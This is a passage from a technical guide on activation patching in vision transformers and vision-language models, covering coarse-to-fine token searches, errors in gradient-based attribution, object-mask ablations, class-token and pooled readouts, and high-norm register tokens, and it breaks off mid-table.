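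Izadi and colleagues didn't compare their blocks with smoothed single-token scores. Their pixel version uses the same 3 × 3 blocks, so smoothing can't explain why activations did better than pixels on CLIP-L/14, but it could explain why nine tokens did better than one. Testing this would take little compute, because the single-token scores already exist from the comparison without padding and only need to be summed over each block. The test should use logits, because probabilities can make additive evidence look like an interaction.

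If the blocks still have the larger effect, the tokens work together, but they may not have to be neighbours. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that when patches in DINOv2-B/14 could attend only to patches beyond a radius of one or two steps, the class token hardly changed. A ViT-B/16 classifier depended less on distant patches. Researchers can test whether adjacency matters by patching in nine adjacent tokens from an object in one run and nine scattered tokens from the same object in another. If the results are the same, the effect depends on the number of object tokens rather than their adjacency.

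## Object regions, token groups and whole layers

Testing each patch position separately at every layer of a 12-layer classifier with 196 image patches takes 12 × 196 = 2,352 patched runs per image pair. Replacing all the positions together, one layer at a time, takes 12. A researcher can save a lot of compute by starting with large token sets and dividing only the ones that have an effect. Large sets also reduce the risk that redundancy between tokens hides an object's effect, because the object's tokens change together.

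### From a whole layer to part of an object

For a ViT-B classifier with one class token, a coarse-to-fine search could look like this:

| Step | What the researcher replaces | Runs per image pair |
|---|---|---|
| Check the code | A block's complete output, at all 197 tokens | 12 |
| Find the depth | A block's attention output or its MLP output, at all 197 tokens | 24 |
| Find the token group | All patch tokens, or the class token alone | 24 |
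| Find the region | The object, the background or a random set of the object's size, in three chosen layers | 9 |
| Divide the region | Each quarter of the object, in the same three layers | 12 |

That makes 81 runs per image pair, or 8,100 for a hundred pairs. Testing every position separately would take 235,200 runs for them. In a vision-language model, the groups are the image tokens, the text tokens of the question and the final token, from which the model predicts the first word of its answer.

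Skipping the parts of an ineffective set avoids most of the runs, but it can miss parts whose effects offset each other. In GPT-2 small, noising all the attention heads had a smaller effect than noising 26 of them, so it is worth dividing one or two ineffective sets anyway. When dividing an object, it also helps to patch in both directions, because either direction alone would be misleading in the nine-token example with a ceiling.

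### Gradient estimates as a first screen

Attribution patching estimates the effect of every patch without running them one by one. For the token at position i in layer ℓ, the estimate is

estimated effect = g(ℓ, i) · (source activation − target activation),

where g(ℓ, i) is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the score changes when that activation changes slightly. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), the method needs two forward passes and one backward pass. One backward pass gives the gradients for all 2,352 positions.

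Its main weakness is that it assumes the rest of the network is linear. In the nine-token example with a ceiling, the gradient at the start of denoising is 25% per token, so the estimates for the whole object add up to 225%, but the true effect is 100%. At the start of noising, the gradient is zero and so is the estimate for the whole object, though the true effect is again 100%. The estimate for a set is always the sum of the estimates for its tokens, so the method can't detect interactions between positions.

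Attention causes similar errors. *AtP* (2024) reports many false negatives for queries and keys when attention is saturated, meaning that a weight is close to zero or one. Suppose a token receives 99% of the attention and a patch lowers its score by 6. The weight falls to 20%, but a linear estimate from the starting gradient gives 93%. To fix this, the paper recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the linear estimate only for the rest of the network.

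Errors also arise later in the network. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found a weak correlation between estimated and true effects for connections between components of a language model (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were about twice the true effects on average. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to the network's response after the patched component. Across 14 combinations of language model and task, the average error for the five most important components was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. One attention head in GPT-2 small ranked seventh by true effect but 27th by estimated effect.

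Zhang and Wang test whether a linear estimate is unreliable by dividing the size of the largest term it omits, ½δᵀHδ, by the size of the estimate. Here δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. In Pythia-410M, the test flagged the 40% of components with a ratio above 0.3. These included 89% of the components with errors above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. Adding the omitted term to the estimate usually reduces the error, but on one task it raised the error from 22% to 47%, and they had to split the correction into smaller steps. The correction treats each component separately, so it leaves out interactions between tokens in a set.

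The only direct comparison here on vision transformers favours real patching over gradient methods. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) looked for the connections between attention heads and MLPs that a ViT-B classifier and the OpenCLIP image encoder need to recognise a class. They removed connections one at a time by substituting the contribution from a corrupted image, in which the object had been inpainted, and kept those whose removal lowered the class score too much. In the ViT-B, keeping fewer than 10% of the connections preserved nearly all of the accuracy. The best gradient method needed about ten times as many connections for similar accuracy, and the basic one did little better than removing connections at random. Some of patching's advantage may come from retesting after each removal, which the gradient methods don't do. The experiment tested connections,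 which have no position in the image, so the gradient methods' error could be different for individual patch tokens.

A gradient screen is still a reasonable way to choose which layers and regions to patch first, but an estimate near zero isn't enough to rule out a layer or region.

### Whole blocks and single sub-modules

Replacing a complete block output at all positions restores the clean answer by construction, so the first 12 runs validate the code but do not localise anything. Models such as Qwen3-VL are an exception because they send features from several encoder blocks to the language model. Replacing a late block's output in these models leaves the features from earlier blocks corrupted, so recovery can fall below 1 even if the code is correct.

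To find the depth at which something happens, the researcher can replace only one term of a block's output:

output = input + attention output + MLP output.

If the researcher replaces only the MLP output, the input remains corrupted, and recovery shows how much that MLP alone can repair. Because the replacement covers all positions, it localises the effect to a layer but not to particular positions.

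*On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* uses this method inside the image encoders of three vision-language models. The corrupted images are photographs degraded by noise, blur, fog and twelve other effects. The score is the logit of the correct option minus the average logit of the wrong ones, and each result is an average over 100 images.

With one exception, replacing a single attention or MLP output recovered no more than about half of the gap. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, replacing the first MLP's output undid much of the damage from blur, while replacing attention outputs in the middle and at the end of the encoder helped with all kinds of damage. In InternVL3-2B, the middle blocks each had a small effect. The exception was the last MLP of Ovis2-4B, which appeared to restore almost everything. But this MLP supplies most of the length of its block's output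 vector, so replacing its output is nearly the same as replacing the whole block's. Comparing the lengths of the three terms in the sum above would reveal this problem in other models too.

Restoring an early sub-module of InternVL3-2B sometimes made the answer worse. The clean output may not fit with the corrupted activations around it, so this result doesn't show that the sub-module is harmful. Liu and colleagues found evidence for such a mismatch in the language-model parts of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. Some attention heads had negative recovery when patched alone, but switching them off in ordinary runs gradually lowered accuracy instead of consistently improving it.

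### Image tokens, text tokens and the final token

Replacing one token group at each layer of a vision-language model shows how far the visual information has travelled by that layer. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* reports results only for the image tokens, using pairs of images that differ in one attribute. Swapping all the image tokens affected the answer mainly in the first third of the language model for simple recognition. For reading text, locating objects and counting, it affected the answer in the first two thirds. The measure counts any changed answer, including one that matches neither image.

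Patching the other groups can show where the information went. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, patched image tokens, text tokens and the final token separately at each layer, mainly in Qwen3-VL-4B. The two images in each pair had different answers to the same question, so recovery measured how far the patch raised the probability of the other image's answer. They limited recovery to between 0 and 1, which hides any negative effects.

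They found two routes by which image information reaches the final token. In the direct route, the final token gets the answer by attending to the image tokens. When the model had to name an object, patching the image tokens had a strong effect throughout the network, while patching the text tokens had none at any layer. In the text-mediated route, information moves from the image to the question's tokens and then to the final token. For questions about the spatial relation between two objects, patching the image tokens had an effect in the early layers but stopped having one in the middle layers, where patching the text tokens began to have an effect.

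The route also depended on the images and the prompt. To locate a single object, the model used the direct route on drawings of coloured shapes and the text-mediated route on photographs. When a question about an object's identity included a list of possible answers, the text tokens had a larger effect, although accuracy was about the same. Salazar and colleagues replicated the main results in LLaVA-1.5, InternVL3.5 and larger versions of Qwen3-VL.

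### Backup routes

Salazar and colleagues then used attention knockout to block attention along each route. The table compares these results for Qwen3-VL-4B with those from another experiment, where they replaced the text tokens at all layers with those from the other image's run so that the text and image tokens supported different answers.

| Task and images | Answers that followed the replaced text tokens | Accuracy change when the final token can't attend to the image | Accuracy change when the text tokens can't attend to the image |
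|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an object, drawings | 0% | 0.0 points | 0.0 points |
| Naming an object, photographs | 3.3% | +1.4 | −2.7 |
| Spatial relation, drawings | 98.0% | 0.0 | −10.5 |
| Spatial relation, photographs | 91.4% | −1.5 | −34.9 |
| Locating an object, drawings | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Locating an object, photographs | 89.9% | +3.6 | −18.3 |

Both the image tokens and the text tokens contain the object's identity, which explains two object-naming results that seem contradictory. When the two groups disagreed, the answer almost always followed the image tokens, but the model did just as well when the final token couldn't attend to the image tokens. Salazar and colleagues showed that the text tokens carry this information by giving the model an image of pure noise and inserting the text tokens from a normal run. The model then named the object correctly in 100% of the drawings and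 82% of the photographs.

An ablation can therefore show what a model is able to do rather than what it normally does. The unchanged accuracy after blocking the direct route shows that the model can manage without that route, but not that it ignores the route in a normal run, when the route is open. The same problem arose with the OR gate, which had two components in place of the two token groups here.

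Salazar and colleagues describe the model as rerouting the information, which may overstate what happens. The text tokens from a normal run already contained the answer, and after the knockout the final token only had to read it from them. They also treat patching with two real images as a measure of what the model normally uses, but it measures which token group has the stronger effect when the two support different answers. In a normal run both groups support the same answer, and the group with the weaker effect may still contribute to it.

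Backup is weaker in some models. In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) blocked the final token in LLaVA-1.5 from attending to an object's tokens and their immediate neighbours. When they did this in all layers, the model lost about a third of its correct answers to questions such as "What is on the bed?". When they blocked only about ten layers at a time, the loss never exceeded 18%, presumably because the final token could still get the information in other layers. A knockout restricted to a few layers can therefore miss a route that the model uses at several depths.

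Image classifiers may also have alternatives of this kind. When Żukowska and colleagues repeated their search for the same class with different photographs, any two of the resulting sets typically had 60–80% of their combined connections in common. They attribute the differences to redundancy, with several overlapping sets able to do the same job. Some of the variation could also come from the order in which the search removes connections.

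Salazar and colleagues recommend combining three tests to distinguish what a model uses from what it could use: patching between two real images, attention knockout, and inserting the text tokens into a run with an uninformative noise image. The last test requires a carefully chosen measure. When the task was to locate shapes in drawings, recovery was only 0.08, even though the correct position was always the most likely of the four permitted answers. The model had given most of the probability to words outside those four, such as "center".

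### Replacing an object's tokens

Neo and colleagues also introduced the region test that later studies of vision-language models adapted. They replaced each of an object's tokens with the same average visual token, computed from 50,000 ImageNet photographs, and checked whether the model could still identify the object. The test needs no second image or matching map because every selected position receives the same vector.

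One study used photographs of small objects in simple scenes. To exclude guesses from context, it kept only those in which the model recognised the object but failed to do so once noise covered it. With LLaVA-1.5, replacing the object's own tokens (12.6 on average) made 33% of the correct answers to questions about objects wrong. Also replacing the ring of adjacent tokens, for 33.4 in total, raised this to 87%. Replacing 40 random tokens had no effect, and replacing 250 of the image's 576 tokens at random affected only 17% of the answers. The location of the replaced tokens therefore matters more than their number.

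In two further tests, the model had to describe the image or answer a yes-or-no question about the object. The published percentages for LLaVA-1.5 in these tests are all multiples of 1/39 or 1/41, which suggests that the tests used about forty photographs, although the filtered dataset contains 4,318. Small differences between the percentages therefore mean little, but the pattern was the same in another model, LLaVA-Phi.

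Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, repeated the experiment with 2,248 objects in 1,720 photographs. The models had to draw a box around an object by giving its coordinates, and to list the objects in the image. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover, passes a threshold. The score averages three thresholds (0.5, 0.7 and 0.9). These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B:

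| Tokens replaced | Share of image tokens | Box score | Object listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 35.3% | 58.1% |
| Object, without its outer ring of tokens | 3% | 31.7% | 55.3% |
| Chosen by gradient | 4% | 22.1% | 48.4% |
| Object | 8% | 5.9% | 19.4% |
| Chosen by gradient | 8% | 15.8% | 44.0% |
| Random | 8% | 35.1% | 56.6% |
| Object and one surrounding ring | 14% | 0.7% | 11.3% |
| High-norm tokens | 1% | 35.1% | 59.5% |

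Replacing the patches in the object mask did more damage than replacing an equally large set chosen by gradients. For small sets, however, patches chosen by gradients did more damage than patches from the middle of the object. Replacing the high-norm tokens made little difference. The study calls these register tokens, although the model didn't learn them as separate tokens.

InternVL3.5-8B receives both tiles and a shrunken copy of the photograph, and each can back up the other. Replacing the object's tokens only in the shrunken copy lowered the model's listing score by 9.5 points, and replacing them only in the tiles lowered it by 6.6. Replacing both lowered it by 50.1 points, which gives an interaction of 50.1 − 9.5 − 6.6 = +34.0. Schaumlöffel and colleagues call this synergy, but an ablation works like noising, where a positive interaction suggests redundancy. For drawing boxes, the losses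 were 36.4 points for the shrunken copy, 9.7 for the tiles and 61.4 for both, so the tiles were a much poorer substitute for the shrunken copy than in listing.

A random control also shows how much damage the replacement token does by itself. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitProbe*, ran the experiment on videos, selecting tokens whose patches lay completely inside the object's box. In one version of LLaVA-OneVision, replacing 100 random tokens cost 14.8% of the correct answers to open questions, and replacing 900 cost 14.7%. A loss that doesn't grow with the number of tokens probably comes from the foreign vector, not from missing information. Replacing 354 object tokens cost 59.5%, so only the difference of about 45 points is good evidence about the object. (Random tokens are scattered, though, which leaves their neighbours in place, so they are a less demanding control than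 a connected region of background.)

The same study replaced the object's tokens with the language model's vector for its name, such as "towel". In one LLaVA-NeXT model, accuracy on open questions was 17.3% of its original level with the average token and 82.9% with the name. Incorrect names reduced accuracy. The language model could therefore answer many of these questions with little information from those positions beyond the object's identity.

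All four studies of object regions described here, including the one by Liu and colleagues below, replace tokens at the input to the language model. By then, the vision encoder may have copied information about the object to tokens outside the mask. The experiments show where that information is when the language model receives it, but not which tokens the encoder used to recognise the object. Using the same mask in a middle layer of the encoder could give a different result.

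The result also depends on how the two images differ. *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* adds noise to the entire photograph, then restores clean tokens in the last encoder block. Recovering half of the gap takes about a third of all patches, and choosing patches by the size or variability of their activations doesn't reduce that number. An object mask would be a poor choice in this case because the noise covers the whole image.

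### Shrinking and growing the mask

Liu and colleagues used the same replacement to test whether a model needs an object's exact outline. They shrank (eroded) or enlarged (dilated) the object mask by one token on each side, so the three token sets, including the original, are nested. Each photograph shows a target object and a reference object. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had to draw a box around each object and choose the spatial relation between them from four options. The box score again averages the three overlap thresholds.

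| Target tokens replaced | Share of image tokens | Target box score | Target box score, random tokens | Relation accuracy | Relation accuracy, random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 84.53% | – | 96.11% | – |
| Eroded mask | 2.24% | 84.58% | 84.46% | 95.93% | 95.97% |
| Exact mask | 4.23% | 19.60% | 84.35% | 94.79% | 95.38% |
| Dilated mask | 6.71% | 2.55% | 83.29% | 89.74% | 94.51% |

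The eroded mask contains about half of the object's tokens, and replacing them had no measurable effect. Also replacing the outer ring, only another 2% of the image's tokens, lowered the box score by 65 points. The score for the reference object hardly changed, so the damage was specific to the target. In the study by Schaumlöffel and colleagues, replacing the eroded mask's tokens also had almost no effect on InternVL3.5-8B, whose box score fell from 72.6% to 72.4%.

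This null result shows that the model can draw the box without the object's interior tokens. In the table, localisation drops sharply only when the outer ring is removed too, which doesn't support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that removing evidence from the object's interior sharply degrades localisation.

It would also be wrong to conclude that the model ignores the interior. The ring and the interior may each be enough alone, as in the example with a ceiling. A test that replaces only the ring and keeps the interior is still missing. If the box score collapses in that test, the model needs the ring, and if it stays high, either part is enough. The ring probably matters more for this task than for naming the object, because a box is defined by an object's outer limits.

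Erosion can also produce a null result by removing every token from a small object. Removing one token from each side reduces a 4 × 4 object to 2 × 2, a 3 × 3 object to a single token and a 2 × 2 object to an empty set. When the set is empty, the model runs unchanged and its score equals the baseline. Reports of results with eroded masks should therefore state how many images had no tokens left, or exclude those images.

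Relation accuracy fell by only 1.3 points with the exact mask, compared with 0.7 for random tokens, even though the model could rarely draw the box. Only the dilated mask clearly lowered accuracy more than its control did (6.4 points against 1.6). Liu and colleagues conclude that spatial relations depend on a rough layout of the scene and not on exact outlines. The results are consistent with that conclusion and with the strip swaps, in which background tokens held information about the order of objects. But the reference object was still in place, and in a picture of two objects its position may be enough to guess the other's. When Liu and colleagues blocked attention to the object tokens in all layers, relation accuracy fell more than when they blocked attention to a random set of the same size.

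LLaVA-1.5-7B also kept its relation accuracy under every mask, but it started at 24.8% on a question with four options. An ablation can't lower a score that is already at chance, so this result provides no evidence either way.

Schaumlöffel and colleagues changed the arrangement inside the object instead of removing tokens. In one experiment, they copied randomly chosen object tokens into the ring around the object, so that a face might have eyes below the mouth. The predicted boxes grew by about one token on each side when one ring was filled, and by about two when two were filled. The researchers call this containerization, meaning that object tokens mark out an area largely regardless of which part of the object each one shows.

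Shuffling the tokens inside the mask gives only partial support. It left LLaVA-1.5-7B's box score at 35.3% and lowered the 13B version's from 47.0% to 45.2%. InternVL3.5-8B's score fell from 72.6% to 37.7%, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of a slight drop. In all three models, shuffling had almost no effect on whether the model listed the object.

In activation patching, a researcher can test the matching map inside an object by shuffling the source object's tokens before copying them. If recovery stays the same, the result doesn't depend on which part of the source object is copied to which part of the target object. If recovery falls, the pairing matters and the researcher needs to justify it.

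## Class tokens, pooled outputs and the layer of the intervention

Replacing the tokens in even a well-chosen object mask has no effect after the point where the model last uses them. That point depends on the readout, the step that turns the final tokens into an answer or into one vector for the whole image.

### How much the readout takes from each token

*Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) defines two standard readouts, the final state of the class token and the average of the final patch tokens. With a class-token readout, replacing patch tokens after the last block doesn't change the output, because no later computation uses them. Replacing a patch token just before the last block can change the output only through the class token's attention to it in that block. The replacement can also change other patch tokens in that block, but there is no later block in which those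 changes could affect the class token.

With mean pooling over N patch tokens and a linear head, the logit for a class is w · (x₁ + … + x_N)/N + b, where w and b are the head's trained weights and offset for that class. Replacing x_i with x_i′ after the last block changes the logit by

w · (x_i′ − x_i) / N.

On a 14 × 14 grid, each token supplies 1/196 of the pooled vector, or about 0.5%, and a nine-token object supplies 4.6%. Effects add up at this point, so positions can't interact unless the model normalises the vector after averaging. These percentages are weights in the average and don't measure how much of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs a patch closes. If the runs still differed only in the nine object tokens, replacing those nine would close the whole gap. Attention has normally spread the difference across the grid by then, so replacing them will probably close much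 less of it.

Attention pooling uses learned weights instead of equal ones. In the image encoder SigLIP 2, a trained query attends to the final patch tokens, and a small network processes the result (*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, 2026). If one of 256 tokens has an attention score 5 higher than the rest, which are all equal, it receives 37% of the weight instead of the 0.4% it would receive under equal weighting. Replacing that token also replaces its key, so the new token may receive a very different weight.

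Current encoders use all of these readouts. The classifier DeiT reads its class token. Swinv2 and PVTv2 have none and average their final patch tokens, according to *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026). Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025), in *SigLIP 2*, describe attention pooling for that whole family. The encoders in *Perception Encoder* (2025) also use attention pooling, but the B and L sizes pool a class token along with the patch tokens, while the largest size has no class token. (The class token stayed in by mistake at first, and the smaller models turned out to work better with it.)

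One encoder can also have several readouts, because researchers attach their own. *DINOv3* measures ImageNet accuracy with a linear classifier on the class token. *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token* (Wyatt, Willoughby and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a DINOv3 classifier that takes the class token joined to the mean of the patch tokens. Replacing a patch token after the last block has no effect on the first classifier and a small effect on the second. A report on patching an encoder should therefore name the readout as well as the encoder.

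### When the class token stops reading

How quickly patch tokens lose their effect between the first and last blocks depends on the model. Each block adds an update to the class token, and the attention part of that update is a sum over heads and source tokens. *TraceCLIP* (2026) uses this sum to separate what each patch token contributes to CLIP's class token at each layer. A researcher can do the same in one ordinary forward pass to find the layer after which the class token receives almost nothing from the object's patch tokens. Information about the object can still reach the class token through other tokens, so the researcher has to confirm the result by patching.

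*Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (Lappe and Giese, 2025) compared four sizes of DINOv2 without registers. In the small, base and large models, the class token changed sharply in the last layer, and the patch tokens contributed substantially to its output. In the giant model, most of the output came from the class token's own previous state, which already closely resembled the final one. (In versions with registers, the larger models also rely heavily on the registers.) Lappe and Giese measured contributions without patching anything, but their results suggest that replacing an object's tokens before the last block could work in the base model and do little in the giant one.

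Tokens that the readout leaves out can still affect the prediction through earlier layers. Wyatt and colleagues also trained a DINOv3 classifier that used only the mean of the patch tokens. When they kept about a tenth of the patch tokens from block 6 onwards, chosen at random in square regions, the prediction stayed the same in 49.4% of cases. This fell to 3.9% when they also removed the class token and the four registers at that block. The patch tokens evidently depended on those five tokens, although the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the class token from that of the registers.

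### A vision transformer that counts

Huang and Chang's shape-counting classifier provides the most direct evidence on how these effects change with depth. They fine-tuned a 12-layer model, pretrained on ImageNet, to count from 1 to 10. Their dataset had 100 synthetic images per count, with a quarter held out for testing. The model reached 100% accuracy on both the training and test images.

On the pair described earlier, in which both images contain the one-patch square but only the clean one contains the rectangle, they ran six patching experiments at every layer:

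| Tokens replaced | Direction | Change in the answer | Layers with this effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | Clean to corrupted | 1 to 2 | Early |
| Rectangle's positions, empty in the source | Corrupted to clean | 2 to 1 | Early |
| Square, present in both images | Clean to corrupted | 1 to 2 | Middle |
| Square, present in both images | Corrupted to clean | 2 to 1 | Middle |
| Class token | Clean to corrupted | 1 to 2 | Last |
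| Class token | Corrupted to clean | 2 to 1 | Last |

Adding or removing the rectangle changes the count as expected, but only in early layers. Copying the class token changes it only in the last layers. Surprisingly, copying the square's token in the middle layers moves the answer towards the count of the image the token came from, even though this neither adds nor removes an object.

Huang and Chang also tested images with three and four objects, numbering the layers from 0:

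| Clean image | Corrupted image | Clean tokens copied | Highest count reached | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle, two squares (3) | Rectangle (1) | Rectangle | 2 | 7–8 |
| Rectangle, two squares (3) | Rectangle (1) | Rectangle, one square | 2 | Not given |
| Rectangle, two squares (3) | Two squares (2) | Both squares | 3 | 6–9 |
| Rectangle, three squares (4) | Rectangle (1) | Rectangle | 2 | 6–8 |
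| Rectangle, three squares (4) | Rectangle (1) | Rectangle, one square | 3 | 6–7 |
| Rectangle, three squares (4) | Rectangle (1) | Rectangle, two squares | Below 4 | Not given |

When the corrupted image showed only the rectangle, none of these patches restored the full count. Huang and Chang conclude that object tokens in the middle layers hold inaccurate count information. That may be right, but each unsuccessful set left out at least one missing square, so the target run still had empty tokens where the clean image had an object. Copying all the missing squares before the first layer would necessarily restore the full count. A layer sweep with that set would be a fairer test. Patching the two unchanged squares did restore the full count of 3 even though the rectangle was still missing, so middle-layer tokens can sometimes carry enough information for the correct total.

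The effects also disappear in later layers. In the four-object case, the rectangle together with one square gave a count of 3 at layers 6–7, 2 at layer 8 and 1 from layer 9 on. A researcher who tested only layer 10 would find that these tokens have no effect on the count.

### Same position and pixels, different content

A square that is unchanged between the two images has the same pixels, index and position code in both, so its token is identical in the two runs before the first block, and replacing it there has no effect. In the middle layers, the two tokens differ because attention has mixed in information from the rest of each image. Matching by index still pairs the right positions, but it no longer ensures that replacing the token transfers only information about the square.

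The same problem affects the object that did change. If replacing its tokens at layer 7 restores the answer, those tokens may contain evidence about the object, or a conclusion about the whole image that is also present in many other tokens. A good control is to replace the tokens of an unchanged object, or of a background region of the same size, at the same layer. If recovery is similar, the result isn't specific to the changed object. It also helps to compare the two runs' vectors at unchanged positions, because the difference between them starts at zero and shows how far the edit has spread by each layer.

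Counting probably makes this mixing easy to detect, because the answer is a property of the whole image. But patch tokens also lose some of their locality in general-purpose encoders. During DINOv3's training, its final patch tokens became steadily more similar to the class token, which the DINOv3 paper interprets as a loss of locality.

### What probes found in the same model

Huang and Chang trained linear probes to read the count from one object token, one background token or the class token. Probe accuracy often didn't match the effect of patching. In the middle layers, the object-token probe was inaccurate, although patching object tokens changed the answer. In the final layers, its accuracy was above 90%, but patching those tokens had no effect. The class-token probe passed 90% in the middle layers, well before patching that token had any effect.

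Some of this disagreement comes from the methods. After the last block, patch tokens can't affect a class-token readout, however much information they hold. The probe also had to choose among ten counts, while a rough signal such as "more than one object" may be enough to change the answer from 1 to 2. And if the probes used the same training split, they had only 750 images for learning to read 768-number vectors, so their low accuracy may partly reflect a lack of data.

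The result for the class token is harder to explain this way, because the probe could read the count from that token in the middle layers. It probably arises because later blocks keep adding information from the target run's patch tokens, which still support the other count. Huang and Chang suggest a similar explanation but call it preliminary.

Other models also contain information that they don't use. In *ResVision* (2026), a linear probe read the number of objects from ten visual tokens with 100% accuracy, for counts from 6 to 20. The language model that received those tokens counted correctly 93–100% of the time when there were fewer objects than tokens, but never when there were more. A probe may also read different tokens from those the model's classifier reads. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) averages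 the patch tokens and leaves out the class token. On the last layer of a large supervised ViT, this probe reached 94.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, although a class-token classifier never reads those final patch tokens.

### How far the counting result generalises

Huang and Chang tested one synthetic task and one checkpoint of one model. They say the pattern held across all 20 image pairs they patched, but they don't give average recovery or the variation between pairs, and they didn't patch background tokens. The layer numbers therefore shouldn't serve as a guide for other models. The order of the effects is better supported, because part of it follows from the architecture. The class token starts identical for all images, and it is the only token the classifier reads at the end.

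In vision-language models, the effect of patching shifts in a similar way from the image tokens to the last token of the prompt, which plays the class token's role. *Counting Circuits* (2026) patched 100 pairs of dot images with the same layout but different counts. Replacing all the image tokens had a strong effect before layer 15 and a much weaker one afterwards. The effect of replacing the last prompt token rose from layer 15 and peaked at layer 23.

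Patching the last token at too early a layer can make it look irrelevant. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) used photographs with altered colours, such as a blue banana, and copied in activations from the normal version. They patched nine models at a layer between about a third and three quarters of the way through. Replacing the last token changed the answer to the normal colour in 0–1% of cases, compared with 51–84% for the image tokens and 60–84% for the whole sequence. They conclude that last-token patching doesn't affect vision-language models, but this can hold only for the layers they tested, because replacing the last token after the final layer replaces the answer.

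The result also depends on what the researcher replaces. Chowdhury, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision–Language Models*, replaced the outputs of attention and MLP modules at the visual tokens with fixed averages. Qwen2.5-VL-3B tolerated this in many early and late layers but not in a band around layers 14–21. The late-layer result fits the handover. In the early layers, the image tokens keep the vectors they already had and lose only that layer's update, so the result doesn't show that the tokens are unimportant there. Replacing the complete tokens in the dot images had a strong effect in early layers.

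### Sweeping the layers by token group

A single layer can't separate these cases, so a researcher should patch each token group at every layer. In an image pair that differs only in the object's patches, with a class-token readout, the recovery at both ends is known in advance:

| Clean tokens copied into the corrupted run | Recovery before the first block | Recovery after the last block |
|---|---|---|
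| Changed object | 1 | 0 |
| All background | 0 | 0 |
| Unchanged region of the object's size | 0 | 0 |
| Class token | 0 | 1 |
| Changed object and class token | 1 | 1 |
| All patch tokens | 1 | 0 |

Any other value at the ends indicates a bug, such as an object mask that misses changed pixels. For a 12-layer model, one sweep over all six sets takes 72 runs per image pair, and a second sweep in the noising direction takes another 72. With mean pooling and no class token, replacing all patch tokens gives a recovery of 1 at every layer, and replacing only the changed object's tokens still has some effect after the last block.

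If the object's curve falls in the middle layers while the curve for the background or the unchanged region rises, information about the object has spread to other patch tokens. If only the class token's curve rises, the class token has probably received that information directly from the object's patches.

The class token should always be copied into the class token's slot. It passes through the same operations as the patch tokens, but Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, found that normalisation before attention pushes the two kinds of vector apart, to a cosine similarity near or below zero. Copying one kind into the other's slot would therefore give the next layer very unusual input.

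### If the class token stays corrupted

Restoring every patch token in a middle layer may still leave the answer wrong. The final class token is its state at that layer plus all later updates:

final class token = class token at layer ℓ + updates from layer ℓ on.

If the researcher restores only the patch tokens at layer ℓ, the class token still holds the evidence it gathered from the corrupted image in earlier blocks. Suppose each of 12 blocks contributes a twelfth of the evidence, and the researcher restores all patch tokens with three blocks left. Recovery is then 3/12, or 25%. Restoring only the class token at the same layer recovers the other 75%.

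Real blocks contribute unequally, but information from early layers persists. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) trained small networks to reproduce a vision transformer's MLP outputs from features of the same and earlier layers. The class token's outputs drew on many earlier layers, whereas the patch tokens' outputs depended mostly on their own layer.

The corrupted class token can also change the restored patch tokens, which attend to it in the next block. Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, found that some background patches in DINOv2-Large gave the class token up to 40% of their attention at layer 15. Blocking patch tokens from attending to the class token in every layer shortened the vectors of these patches by 76% on average. Language models avoid this problem if each token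 can attend only to earlier ones, since the image tokens then can't attend to the last prompt token.

To measure this feedback, a researcher can restore all patch tokens again at every later layer, as the blank-image method does when it holds its tokens fixed over a range of layers. From layer ℓ on, all the patch tokens that the class token attends to are then clean. If recovery is higher than after a single restoration, the corrupted class token or a corrupted register was changing the patch tokens. Any remaining gap comes from what the class token or the registers already held.

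Patching the object and the class token together tests whether the evidence is split between them. Suppose that at layer 8, patching the object alone gives a recovery of 0.3, the class token alone 0.4, and both together 0.9. Part of the evidence has then reached the class token and the rest is still in the object's tokens, which fits the denoising interaction of +0.2 (0.9 − 0.3 − 0.4). If patching both gives only 0.4, the object's tokens add nothing to what the class token already holds.

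## Register tokens and high-norm patch tokens

In many vision transformers, a few patch tokens from plain areas such as sky or wall lose much of their local content partway through the network and store information about the whole image instead. Researchers call these high-norm tokens, or outliers, because their vectors have an unusually large norm (length). Their positions usually differ between images. Copying patch tokens by index can therefore replace a high-norm token with an ordinary one, or the reverse, and change the answer for reasons unrelated to what either patch shows.

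### Where high-norm tokens appear

Darcet and colleagues found high-norm patch tokens while investigating bright spots in DINOv2's attention maps. In the largest DINOv2 model, which has 40 layers, most of the final patch tokens had a norm below 100, but 2.37% had a norm above 150. These high-norm tokens began to differ from the rest around layer 15. The patches they came from looked much like their neighbours, so the model could overwrite those tokens without losing much information about the image.

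Darcet and colleagues then trained linear probes on single tokens. Each probe had to predict either the token's position in the grid or what the photograph showed:

| Probe's task | Accuracy from an ordinary token | Accuracy from a high-norm token |
|---|---|---|
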